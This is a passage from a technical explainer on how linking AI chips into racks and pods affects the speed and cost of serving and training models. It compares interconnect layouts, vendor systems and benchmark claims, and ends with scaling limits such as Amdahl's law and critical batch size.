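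A pipeline raises a group's total output, but unlike a faster chip, it doesn't shorten a user's wait for an answer. Each token still has to pass through every layer in turn.

### Why experts spread more widely than slices

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of a layer's experts. Developers can therefore put different experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it uses. Every chip may have tokens for every other chip, so this exchange is an all-to-all. A second all-to-all returns the results.

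With slices, every chip must send partial sums for all the tokens, however many chips there are, whereas with experts each chip sends only its own tokens. Doubling the number of chips in that case halves the tokens on each one, so the traffic per chip falls along with the work.

Suppose each of the 4,096 tokens in the earlier example goes to eight experts. On 8 chips, each chip sends about 235 megabytes in the two exchanges, the same as in one all-reduce. On 72 chips, each sends 29 megabytes, compared with 265 in an all-reduce. In general, each chip sends *k*/*n* times as much data in the two exchanges as in one all-reduce, where *k* is the number of experts per token and *n* is the number of chips.

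| On 72 chips | Two all-reduces (slices) | Two all-to-alls (experts) |
|---|---|---|
| At 900 GB/s | 0.59 ms | 0.03 ms |
| At 50 GB/s | 10.6 ms | 0.59 ms |

If the layer does as much arithmetic per token as before, its matrix work still takes 0.16 milliseconds on 72 chips. The exchange takes much less time than that over NVLink but more over the slower network. Experts can therefore spread across a whole scale-up domain, but spreading them further usually slows them down.

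Patel and colleagues describe an all-to-all as more demanding than an all-reduce, but also say experts need less communication than slices. These claims can both be true because an all-to-all moves less data per chip in a large group, but it connects every pair of chips, and the pattern changes with every batch.

The work can also be divided unevenly among the chips. If four tokens each choose eight experts at random, and 32 chips share the experts equally, more than a third of the chips will be idle while others have several tokens waiting. Slices avoid this because each chip holds part of every expert and so gets an equal share of the work. Patel and colleagues report that slices generally work better when there are few users, that experts work better when there are many, and that systems with a moderate number of users often combine the two.

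### Pooled memory

Chips that generate text spend much of their time reading weights, so a group's combined memory bandwidth matters as much as its combined arithmetic. *How to Think About TPUs*, in How To Scale Your Model, describes a model with 200 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 400 gigabytes. If 32 TPU v4 chips each hold an equal share, they can read the whole model in about 10 milliseconds. One chip couldn't hold the model, and even if it could, it would take about a third of a second to read it.

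Each chip can read its own memory much faster than it can read another chip's. At NVIDIA's lowered figures, Rubin reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second but can receive only 1.5 over NVLink, so fetching weights from another chip takes about 13 times as long. Pooling memory works because developers leave the weights in place and move the tokens. In the worked layer, one token takes up 32 kilobytes, while the weights take up 6.4 gigabytes. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system with a single set of memory addresses for all 4,096 chips and 128 tebibytes of memory in total, but software has to manage every transfer between chips.

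Pooling also avoids storing and reading the same weights many times. Patel and colleagues compare ways to serve DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion weights. A group of 32 GPUs can hold one copy, with about 21 billion weights on each GPU. Five separate groups of eight would need five copies and have to read 3.35 trillion weights in total.

The same reasoning applies to Rubin packages that serve such a model with 8-bit weights.

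| Per package | Groups of 8 | One group of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored | 84 GB | 9 GB |
| Time to read them | 4.4 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Memory left for users' caches | 204 GB | 279 GB |

The larger group can hold over a third more cached conversations per package and spends much less time reading weights for each round of tokens. The calculation assumes that the chips divide all the weights equally and that each round uses every expert. In practice, developers often copy the attention weights to every chip, which reduces the gain. Linking still gives each chip more usable memory without improving the chip itself.

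### Switches and tori

Engineers can connect the chips in a scale-up domain in two main ways. In a switched network, such as NVIDIA's, every chip connects to a set of switches, and any chip can send data to any other through one switch. In a torus, which Google has long used for its TPUs, each chip connects directly to its neighbours in a grid, and the ends of each row connect to form a ring. Each chip in a three-dimensional torus has six neighbours. Data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between.

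The torus suits all-reduces, since a ring all-reduce only sends data between neighbours, and with a large amount of data it takes about the same time however long the ring is. All-to-alls are harder, because a message that travels eight hops uses capacity on eight links. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. Dividing that torus in half across its long side puts 512 chips on each side, with 128 links between the halves. In an even all-to-all, each chip sends half its data to the other side. Four chips share each crossing link, so each chip can send that half at only a quarter of a link's speed. Its total sending speed is therefore at most half that of a single link, or a twelfth of what its six links could carry.

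| Layout | Chips | Longest path | Usable share of a chip's bandwidth in an all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of switches | 72 | 1 switch | all |
| 4 × 4 × 4 torus | 64 | 6 hops | one third |
| 8 × 8 × 16 torus | 1,024 | 16 hops | one twelfth |

These shares are theoretical maximums. They suggest a torus can grow very large and still suit copies and slices, but becomes much less suitable for experts as it grows.

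A switched network is harder to enlarge than a torus. Each switch needs a port for every chip, so the number of ports limits the size of the group, as *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) explains. Larger groups need a second layer of switches, which adds cables and delay. A torus needs only six links per chip at any size, and *How To Scale Your Model* calls TPUs "dramatically cheaper and simpler to wire together".

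That cost advantage depends on the price of switches. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026) compared a torus with a Clos network, which has several layers of switches. The Clos network was cheaper if a switch's price rises no faster than its number of ports, but more expensive if the price rises with the square of that number. For scale-up networks, *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) warns that switch costs grow quickly because the bandwidth per GPU and the number of GPUs keep rising. It considers a compromise, used by Huawei, in which each chip connects directly to every other chip in its row along each dimension. With 4 × 4 × 4 chips, each would need nine links instead of the torus's six, but no two chips would be more than three hops apart.

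Switches are also more flexible, since developers can group any chips in the domain without losing speed. A torus works best when a job occupies a complete block. Smaller pieces lose the links that join the ends of each row, which typically doubles communication time. Google reduces this problem with optical circuit switches, which use mirrors to redirect light between fibres. The optical switches set up the torus before a job starts, and they don't read the data or choose a route for each message. Google can build a 256-chip torus from any four idle blocks of 64, whereas its previous system needed 256 adjacent idle chips. Jouppi and colleagues put the optical equipment at less than 5 per cent of the system's cost.

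The mirrors also let Google change the shape of a torus, making it long and thin for a pipeline or twisting it by connecting the ends of some rows to different rows. Twisting raised all-to-all speed by 63 per cent on 128 chips and 31 per cent on 256. Jouppi and colleagues simulated a version that used InfiniBand between groups of eight chips. All-reduces took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but the researchers estimated that training might slow by as little as 10 per cent, since communication takes up only part of the time. Google's design was faster partly because its links had twice InfiniBand's bandwidth.

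Google's latest training chip keeps the torus, but the version for serving models uses a layout called Boardfly. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that Boardfly has more direct links between distant groups of chips and cuts the longest path between 1,024 chips from 16 hops to seven. It attributes the change to mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to send a token to any other, and claims up to 50 per cent lower latency for workloads that communicate heavily.

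In simulations, *RAPID-LLM* (2025) also found that training and serving suit different layouts. Extra connections sped up text generation by up to 3.2 times on a wafer-scale system but didn't help training, where total bandwidth mattered more than the number of hops. But fewer hops don't guarantee lower latency. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* reports early tests in which Google's torus often delivered small messages between experts sooner than NVIDIA's switches, despite using more hops.

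## Racks and pods that work as one accelerator, and what tests show

Chipmakers now offer systems that join between 72 and more than 9,000 chips with fast links. In the nearest thing to a controlled test, NVIDIA packages in a rack of 72 each produced almost three times as much text as similar packages in servers of eight, but only when each user received text at a moderate speed. At high speeds the advantage disappeared. Vendors advertise gains of 30-fold or more, but those figures also include the effects of more memory, shorter number formats and better software. They also depend heavily on the speed at which the tester compares the systems.

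### The main systems

| System | Chips | Link bandwidth per chip | Layout | Pooled memory | Peak at 8 bits | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | One layer of switches | 21 TB | 0.36 exaFLOP/s | 101 kW, packages only |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3.0 TB/s | One layer of switches | 21 TB | 1.26 exaFLOP/s | 166 kW, packages only |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra (planned) | 144 | not confirmed | Switches | up to 144 TB | 2.5 to 5 exaFLOP/s | 600 kW in the 2025 plan |
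| AMD Helios | 72 | 3.6 TB/s | Switches | 31 TB | 1.4 exaFLOP/s | – |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 1.2 TB/s | Torus | 1,770 TB | 42.5 exaFLOP/s | about 10 MW |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 2.4 TB/s | Torus | about 2,000 TB | 121 exaFLOP/s at 4 bits | – |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.7 TB/s | Switches with optical links | 49 TB | 0.3 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits | about 560 kW |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | up to 2 TB/s | Tiers, fastest between neighbours | 1,150 TB | 8 exaFLOP/s | – |

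Bandwidth is the total for both directions, which is how the makers report it. The GB300 figures come from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), and the Vera Rubin figures are 72 times the specifications of one package. The range for Rubin Ultra assumes packages with either two or four dies, each as fast as Rubin's. The AMD, Google and Huawei figures are mostly those the companies announced before or at launch. The companies may have revised some since, as NVIDIA did with Rubin. The power figure for CloudMatrix is a 2025 SemiAnalysis estimate.

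The number of chips in a pod is the number that share its fast links, and is a poor guide to how much computing a customer can buy. An Ironwood pod has 118 times the 8-bit peak of a GB300 rack because it has 128 times as many chips. A customer could get the same peak by buying 118 GB300 racks, but would have to join them with a slower network.

Ironwood has two successors, the TPU 8t in the table for training and the TPU 8i for serving models. The TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8.6 terabytes per second, according to Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026). It uses the Boardfly layout instead of a torus.

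AMD's Helios rack matches the size of NVIDIA's and has more memory in each package. According to *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026), the MI455X package in Helios has 432 gigabytes, 50% more than Rubin.

### Huawei: more chips in place of faster ones

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the clearest example of a company making up for weaker chips by linking more of them. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, is half as fast as the H100 of 2022 and a seventh as fast as NVIDIA's B300, the server version of the package in the GB300 rack. At 8 bits, the B300 is closer to five times as fast as the Ascend 950. The sevenfold gap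 probably reflects the B300's fast 4-bit circuits.

The table compares Huawei's systems with NVIDIA's racks. The CloudMatrix column uses 16-bit peaks and the others use 8-bit peaks.

| Huawei's system relative to NVIDIA's | CloudMatrix 384 and GB200 NVL72 | Atlas 950 and GB300 NVL72 | Atlas 950 and Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3× | 114× | 114× |
| Speed per chip | 0.31× | 0.20× | 0.06× |
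| Speed of the system | 1.7× | 22× | 6× |

The drawback of this approach is its higher power use. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts and the GB200 rack about 145. By these estimates, CloudMatrix uses 3.9 times the power for 1.7 times the speed, so it performs 43% as many operations per watt.

The Atlas 950's efficiency depends on how much power its newer chips need. In CloudMatrix, each chip accounts for 1.46 kilowatts, including its share of the network. At that rate, an Atlas 950 would draw about 12 megawatts and deliver 0.7 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt at 8 bits, roughly a quarter of what the GB200 rack delivers. To match the GB200 rack's efficiency, Huawei would have to cut power to about 0.4 kilowatts per chip, including the network.

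A Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia gives a rough check on these ratios. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study the site. It puts the campus's AI computing capacity at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, and the campus's power capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. If Huawei uses all 286 megawatts, the campus delivers about a quarter as much computing per watt as Colossus 2.

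System peaks also overstate Huawei's advantage on work that chips have to share closely. When chips split a layer with a width of 16,384, exchanging data takes as long as the arithmetic at about 23 CloudMatrix chips or 19 GB300 packages. The 23 Huawei chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 18 petaFLOP/s, and the 19 NVIDIA packages have 47. So although CloudMatrix's total peak is 1.7 times as high, it can run a single split layer at only about 0.4 times the speed. Using weaker chips doesn't raise this limit, because it depends almost entirely on the bandwidth of each chip's links.

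Huawei can still use the remaining chips for other layers, other experts or other users. Somala and Bye explain that it would be impractical to give thousands of chips full bandwidth to one another at once, so Huawei gives nearby chips more bandwidth than distant ones. Software has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. NVIDIA needs to compromise less, because its faster chips let developers fit the same work into a smaller group.

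Linking also can't increase the number of chips Huawei makes. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, and NVIDIA to make about six million with roughly 25 times as much total computing power. Huawei's whole output would fill about 183 Atlas 950 systems. If it took seven Ascend chips to replace each NVIDIA chip, replacing NVIDIA's output would take 42 million.

The next Atlas system will have 15,488 chips and reach 120 exaFLOP/s, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. That is about 7.7 petaFLOP/s per chip, presumably at 4-bit precision. As the title suggests, Huawei already has too few chips for customers at home. A company with that shortage can't supply a whole market, but it can build a few very large systems, which may matter more than its total output for some training runs.

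### Why the reported gains are so large

Serving systems trade total output against the speed each user sees, which testers call interactivity and measure in tokens per second per user. A performance ratio between two systems therefore holds only at the interactivity where testers measured it.

The best-known independent figure comes from InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that ran on nearly a thousand GPUs in early 2026. At 75 tokens per second per user, Patel and colleagues found that a package in the GB200 rack produced up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100. For the GB300 rack, the largest gain over the H100 was 65-fold with both at 8 bits and 100-fold with the GB300 at 4 bits. The H100s were a strong baseline because they shared experts across servers, processed prompts on separate GPUs and predicted several tokens at a time.

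A rough estimate from the two GB300 figures is that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers multiplied the largest gain by about 1.5. Faster arithmetic accounts for another factor of 2.5, the ratio of the two packages' 8-bit peaks. The remaining factor of 26 comes from links, memory, software and the choice of interactivity.

A simple model shows how much a newer system's measured advantage can depend on the choice of interactivity. Suppose an older system takes 18 milliseconds, plus one millisecond per user served, to produce one token for every user. A newer system halves both times. If each user must get *s* tokens per second, the older system's total output is 1,000 × (1 − 0.018*s*) tokens per second and the newer system's is 2,000 × (1 − 0.009*s*).

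| Tokens per second for each user | Older system's output | Newer system's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 820 | 1,820 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 460 | 1,460 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 55 | 10 | 1,010 | 101 |

The newer system never becomes more than twice as fast. The ratio grows so large because the older system can barely reach 55 tokens per second, which leaves it almost no capacity for additional users. Even a correctly measured 55-fold gain is therefore a poor guide to how the two systems compare for a customer who accepts slower answers.

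Real systems show the same trade-off between total output and the speed of each request. In November 2026 MLCommons, an industry group, published results for Vera Rubin in MLPerf Endpoints, a new test based on the work of AI agents. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system produced 804 tokens per second when handling five requests at once, or 161 per request. With 1,536 requests at once, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per request, and a tenth of the requests waited more than nine seconds for their first token.

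Other comparisons of the GB300 with Hopper, the H100's generation, show smaller gains. NVIDIA reports up to a 15-fold gain per megawatt on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports a 20-fold gain in a benchmark that counts how many agents a system can support.

Training benefits less than serving from linking GPUs into racks, partly because much of its traffic can cross a slow network. When NVIDIA introduced the GB200 rack, it projected a 30-fold gain over the H100 in generating text but only a fourfold gain in training. The training comparison was between about 32,800 H100s in servers of eight and the same number of GB200 GPUs in racks of 72. Peak 8-bit speed per GPU rose 2.5-fold, so links, memory and everything else together contributed at most a further factor of about 1.6.

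### Epoch's index

Epoch AI has tried to replace FLOP/s with a measure that accounts for memory and links. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced this measure, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026. The index models how much agent work a chip can serve, with the GB300 as the unit. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 package has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on these workloads. The GB300's 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high, so comparing the two by FLOP/s would underestimate the gain tenfold.

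Epoch also modelled the B300 in ordinary servers of eight, and found that the same silicon had about 1.9 times as much capacity per package in the rack. This makes it possible to split the total:

25 ≈ 2.5 × 1.9 × 5.3

The factor of 2.5 comes from arithmetic, and the 1.9 comes mostly from linking 72 packages instead of eight. The remaining 5.3 comes from memory, 4-bit arithmetic and how they interact with the workload, so linking contributed less to the gain than these other changes did. The factors might have differed if Epoch had made the changes in another order, since a larger group also gives each package more usable memory.

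Memory matters a lot for agents because their conversations grow very long. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights needs 500 gigabytes to store them. If its cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, the figure Epoch AI gives for the open model Kimi K2.6, a session of 88,000 tokens needs another 3.1 gigabytes.

| | Server with 8 H100s | Server with 8 B300s | GB300 rack with 72 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
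| Total memory | 640 GB | 2,304 GB | 20,736 GB |
| Memory left after the weights | 140 GB | 1,804 GB | 20,236 GB |
| Sessions per package | 6 | 73 | 91 |

The newer package can hold about 13 times as many sessions even though it has only 3.6 times as much memory, because the weights take up most of the older server. Going from eight packages to 72 adds another 25 per cent. The H100 can store weights in 4 bits but can't calculate in that format. Developers can reduce the H100's disadvantage by spreading the model over several servers or moving idle caches to cheaper memory.

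Tests of real systems show the same effect on a smaller scale. The B300 has about 50 per cent more memory than the B200. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that a server with eight B300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro had room for 43 million cached tokens, compared with 22 million for one with eight B200s.

The index is a model whose results depend on assumptions about how efficiently real software uses the hardware. In Epoch AI's earlier estimate for a GB200 rack, for example, peak specifications alone gave about 640,000 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 with prompts of 8,000 tokens. Fitting the model to 111 InferenceX runs lowered the figure to 400,000. The fit implied that the packages used only 30 per cent of their memory bandwidth, a figure that is low partly because it also accounts for the time they spent exchanging data.

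Epoch has also applied the index to chip sales. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 1.8-fold difference comes from a change in the mix of chips, which can't continue forever. Suppose there are only two kinds of chip, and the newer has ten times as much agent capacity per FLOP/s. If its share of all computing power rises from 20 to 44 per cent, average agent capacity per FLOP/s rises 1.8-fold. Raising its share from there to 100 per cent would only double the average. After that, agent capacity would grow no faster than FLOP/s unless a later generation brought a similar jump.

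### The same chip in groups of eight and 72

InferenceX provides the best measurement of the effect of linking, because the GB200 rack and the B200 server use nearly the same package. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each package in the rack produced slightly less than three times as much as one in the server. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token. At that speed, so few users can share a system that the work fits within eight packages.

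The comparison is imperfect because the rack's packages also have about 11 per cent higher peak speeds, so linking accounts for perhaps a 2.6-fold gain out of the nearly threefold total. Software for sharing experts across many packages was also still improving, and the rack's maximum output had risen 20 per cent in little more than a month. Even so, the measured range of about 1 to 3 is consistent with Epoch's modelled average of 1.9 and far below 55.

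SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* argues that either rack will beat any eight-GPU server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the model needs hundreds of exchanges between experts for each token and the network outside the rack is too slow for them. The GB300 rack produced up to 2.83 times the output of the GB200 rack. Both racks have 72 GPU packages, so that gain can't come from linking more of them.

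Racks have done less well in tests with agents. AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX, replays recorded coding sessions, in which the system can reuse most of the text from earlier turns. On MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion weights, B200 and B300 servers produced more tokens per dollar than the GB200 and GB300 racks. The best B300 setup divided the model between only two packages. Quilici and colleagues attribute the racks' results to a bottleneck in the program that assigns requests to packages, and to software that nobody had yet tuned for spreading this model widely. Racks also cost more, so a customer who can't use the additional links pays for them without benefit.

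This depends largely on the model's size. MiniMax M3 takes up about 216 gigabytes at 4 bits, so even two packages have plenty of room left for caches. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up about 1.5 terabytes in its 4-bit format, more than the 1.44 terabytes in a server of eight B200s. Developers have to link more than eight B200s to run it.

More memory per package can sometimes replace links, though. A server with eight of AMD's MI355X packages has about 2.3 terabytes of memory and can hold Kimi K3 alone. It produced more output per dollar than the GB300 rack over part of the range that Quilici and colleagues tested, where a complete answer took 40 to 60 seconds. AMD used its own specialised software for this result, while the rack ran the more general vLLM.

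Adding storage to one server probably helped it more than joining it to a larger group of GPUs would have. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, in which eight B300s served 512 agent sessions for eight hours. Without the added storage, 60 per cent of the work of reading prompts was spent on text the system had already processed. Keeping the results of that work on shared solid-state drives raised output 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, and the test overloaded the GPUs' own memory, which favours its product. But the gain is larger than any researchers have measured from moving the same packages into a rack.

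Google's Ironwood shows that a torus layout can compete with NVIDIA's switches. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) found that on Kimi K3, Ironwood was competitive with the GB300 rack in tokens per dollar, and produced 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X. On Qwen3.5 at 8 bits, Ironwood beat the GB300 at every speed tested. These results depend on what Google charges as well as on how well its links work, so they don't measure the value of a 9,216-chip pod. They still suggest that a torus is no serious handicap for serving current mixture-of-experts models.

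### From the GB300 to Vera Rubin

In August 2026 NVIDIA claimed that a Vera Rubin rack did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as a GB300 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at up to 35 times lower cost per token (Koparkar 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). NVIDIA made the measurements itself with the AgentX workload, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them.

The gain can't come from linking more packages, because both racks hold 72. Nor do the hardware specifications come anywhere near it.

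| Per package | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Ratio | Ratio per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit peak | 15 petaFLOP/s | 35 petaFLOP/s | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Memory size | 288 GB | 288 GB | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Link bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Maximum power | 1.4 kW | 2.3 kW | 1.6 | – |

No specification improves more than 1.5-fold per watt, so most of the claimed 30-fold gain must come from software and from comparing the racks at a speed the GB300 could barely reach.

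NVIDIA's MLPerf Endpoints results are detailed enough to show this. The test used Kimi K3 and required at least 50 tokens per second per user. These figures come from NVIDIA (2026), except for the last three rows, which are calculated from the others.

| | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 48 | 32 | 0.67 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 | 21 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56.2 | 50.4 | 0.90 |
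| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 | 19 |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW | 1.7 |
| Requests per package | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Tokens per second per package | 46 | 1,294 | 28 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 | 11 |

Vera Rubin achieved this with fewer linked packages than the GB300. The GB300 served only one request per package, near the low end of its useful range, where it reads many weights to produce very few tokens. It also ran 12 per cent faster per user than Vera Rubin, so it could probably have served somewhat more requests at exactly 50 tokens per second.

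NVIDIA also compared the systems with the same number of requests. Across three models, each user got answers three to five times as fast on Vera Rubin. This is a more useful guide to the system's improvement than the 11-fold gain per kilowatt or the 28-fold gain per package for the same hardware. The Vera Rubin results were provisional when published. They are roughly in line with the fivefold gain per dollar over the GB200 rack that SemiAnalysis measured on engineering samples in July.

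Software could still change the ratio in either direction. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA raised the GB300 rack's output on DeepSeek R1 2.7-fold in six months without changing the hardware. doubleAI found that its tuned software made B200s faster than every comparable published GB300 result. Differences between a new rack and an old one in tests may therefore partly reflect which one engineers tuned more recently for that model.

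AMD's first results for Helios-generation hardware are also close to what its specifications suggest. Hart reports that AMD says the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1 in an MLPerf test, up to 30 per cent more than NVIDIA's published Vera Rubin result. The test measures output with no limit on how long users wait, so fast links matter less. AMD's package has a 4-bit peak about 15 per cent higher than Rubin's, and its larger memory lets it process more requests at once.

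### Whether rack-level gains are running out

Dettmers predicted in December 2025 that gains from better racks would run out in 2026 or 2027. NVIDIA's record so far supports this prediction if it refers to the number of linked packages. The company has kept 72 packages per rack from the GB200 to Vera Rubin, and has reportedly delayed the 144-package Kyber rack to 2028. Google's training pod grew only 4 per cent between Ironwood and its successor.

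Increasing the rack size again would also bring a smaller gain. In the earlier example with a trillion weights, going from 8 to 72 packages raised the memory left for caches from 226 to 281 gigabytes per package, but going to 144 would raise it only to 285. Larger models would benefit more. For Kimi K3, going from 72 to 144 packages would free about 4 per cent more memory. A larger rack would still let more packages share the reading of the weights, which helps users who want fast answers.

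If Dettmers meant the output of a whole rack, results from 2026 already contradict the prediction. Vera Rubin's gains of three to five times at the same load are large, even though faster packages and better software explain most of them. Engineers are still finding gains in racks that customers already own. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes that developers, using AgentX as their benchmark, made to open-source serving software. The software for spreading work widely across a rack is still unfinished for some models.

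The prediction fits other companies less well, even on size. AMD is only now moving from servers of eight GPUs to racks of 72, so it has not yet made the gain that NVIDIA made with the GB200. Huawei plans to go from 384 chips to 8,192 and then to 15,488. NVIDIA has described a system that would join eight of its 72-package racks over NVLink. A working version would show whether the pause at 72 is due to a limit on what links can add or only because the next rack is hard to build.

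## Where adding linked chips stops helping

Each chip added to a linked group helps less than the one before, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. The speed of a single answer is already close to its limit. With current links, a model with 100 layers can generate at most about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second, however many chips share it. Training has more room, since the largest known run would have to grow about fortyfold before data movement seriously slowed a cluster of H100s, and much further before extra chips became useless. Distance and failures also restrict how many chips engineers can link, but both problems are easier to solve.

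### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the sequential part of a job limits how much parallel hardware can speed it up. If a share *s* of the job must run in sequence and *n* chips divide the rest equally,

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5 per cent of a job is sequential, eight chips finish it 5.9 times as fast as one, 72 chips 15.8 times as fast and 1,000 chips 19.6 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 times however many chips are added.

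Real systems can do much worse. *SiFAR* measured how long the small model Llama-3.1-8B takes to generate a token for one user. One H200 took 2.73 milliseconds and eight took 1.43, so eight were only 1.9 times as fast. If Amdahl's law explained the whole shortfall, 46 per cent of the work would be sequential, and no number of GPUs could be more than 2.2 times as fast as one. But part of the lost time comes from exchanges between GPUs, which a single chip doesn't need. Without them, eight GPUs would take about 1.0 millisecond, still only 2.7 times as fast as one.

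The law applies to a job of fixed size. Developers often use extra chips to train a larger model or serve more users instead, which adds parallel work. The limit therefore matters most when a user is waiting for an answer or a developer wants a training run to finish within months.

### The critical batch size

In training, the chips can process all the tokens in a batch at the same time, but each step has to wait for the updated weights from the previous step.

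A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the model needs fewer steps. Beyond a certain size, though, the gradient is already accurate enough that more tokens hardly improve it. Researchers call this the critical batch size. In a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, the progress made in one step is

progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

The table shows what this implies for a whole run, relative to the fewest possible steps and the fewest possible tokens.

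| Batch size relative to the critical size | Steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

Increasing the batch size to 16 times the critical size cuts the number of training steps by less than half compared with the critical size, but uses more than eight times as much computing.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off during training. They trained a model with a billion weights in 43 per cent fewer steps than the original run, with a slightly better result, by starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew.

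The critical batch size also grows with the amount of training data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that training on more tokens changes how batch size affects the number of steps, while making the model larger barely changes it. According to a fit quoted in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the critical size is about 23 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. For 20 trillion tokens, that gives about 41 million, although this extrapolates far beyond the small models used for the fit. Ten times as much data would allow a batch only about three times as large, so the number of sequential steps would still rise 3.4-fold.

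### The largest possible training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this to estimate the largest run that could finish in three months. They assume that each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and that each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the exchange between chips. The calculation then goes as follows:

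- A model with 100 layers needs at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, per step.
- Three months therefore leave time for about 2.2 billion steps.
- With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can train on about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- At 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using compute efficiently, the model can have about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights.
- At six operations per weight for each token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

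Epoch AI made a similar estimate with quite different assumptions. The table shows its estimate for fast links within servers. The figure of 900 layers follows from Epoch's rule for how depth grows with model size.

| | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 months | 9 months |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens |
| Layers | 100 | about 900 |
| Minimum delay per layer in each step | 36 microseconds | 120 microseconds |
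| Largest model | 440 trillion weights | 700 trillion weights |
| Largest run | 2 × 10³¹ operations | 6 × 10³¹ operations |

The results are close because Epoch's deeper model and longer delays offset its larger batch and longer run. Once Epoch included the slower links between servers and let the batch grow with the model, its estimates ranged from about 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² operations.

Both estimates may be too high for the models developers now build. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 360 tokens for each weight the model uses at a time, 18 times the ratio in these calculations. At that ratio, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 2.2 billion steps would allow a run of only about 10³⁰ operations.

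Even that is far larger than any current run. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ for Mythos and Spud, two frontier models of 2026, based on how many chips a developer could use for three months.

### Data movement slows training sooner

Adding chips becomes inefficient long before it stops helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated clusters of H100 servers to find the point where utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. They call mixture-of-experts models "sparse" and all others "dense".

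| Cluster | Dense models | Sparse models |
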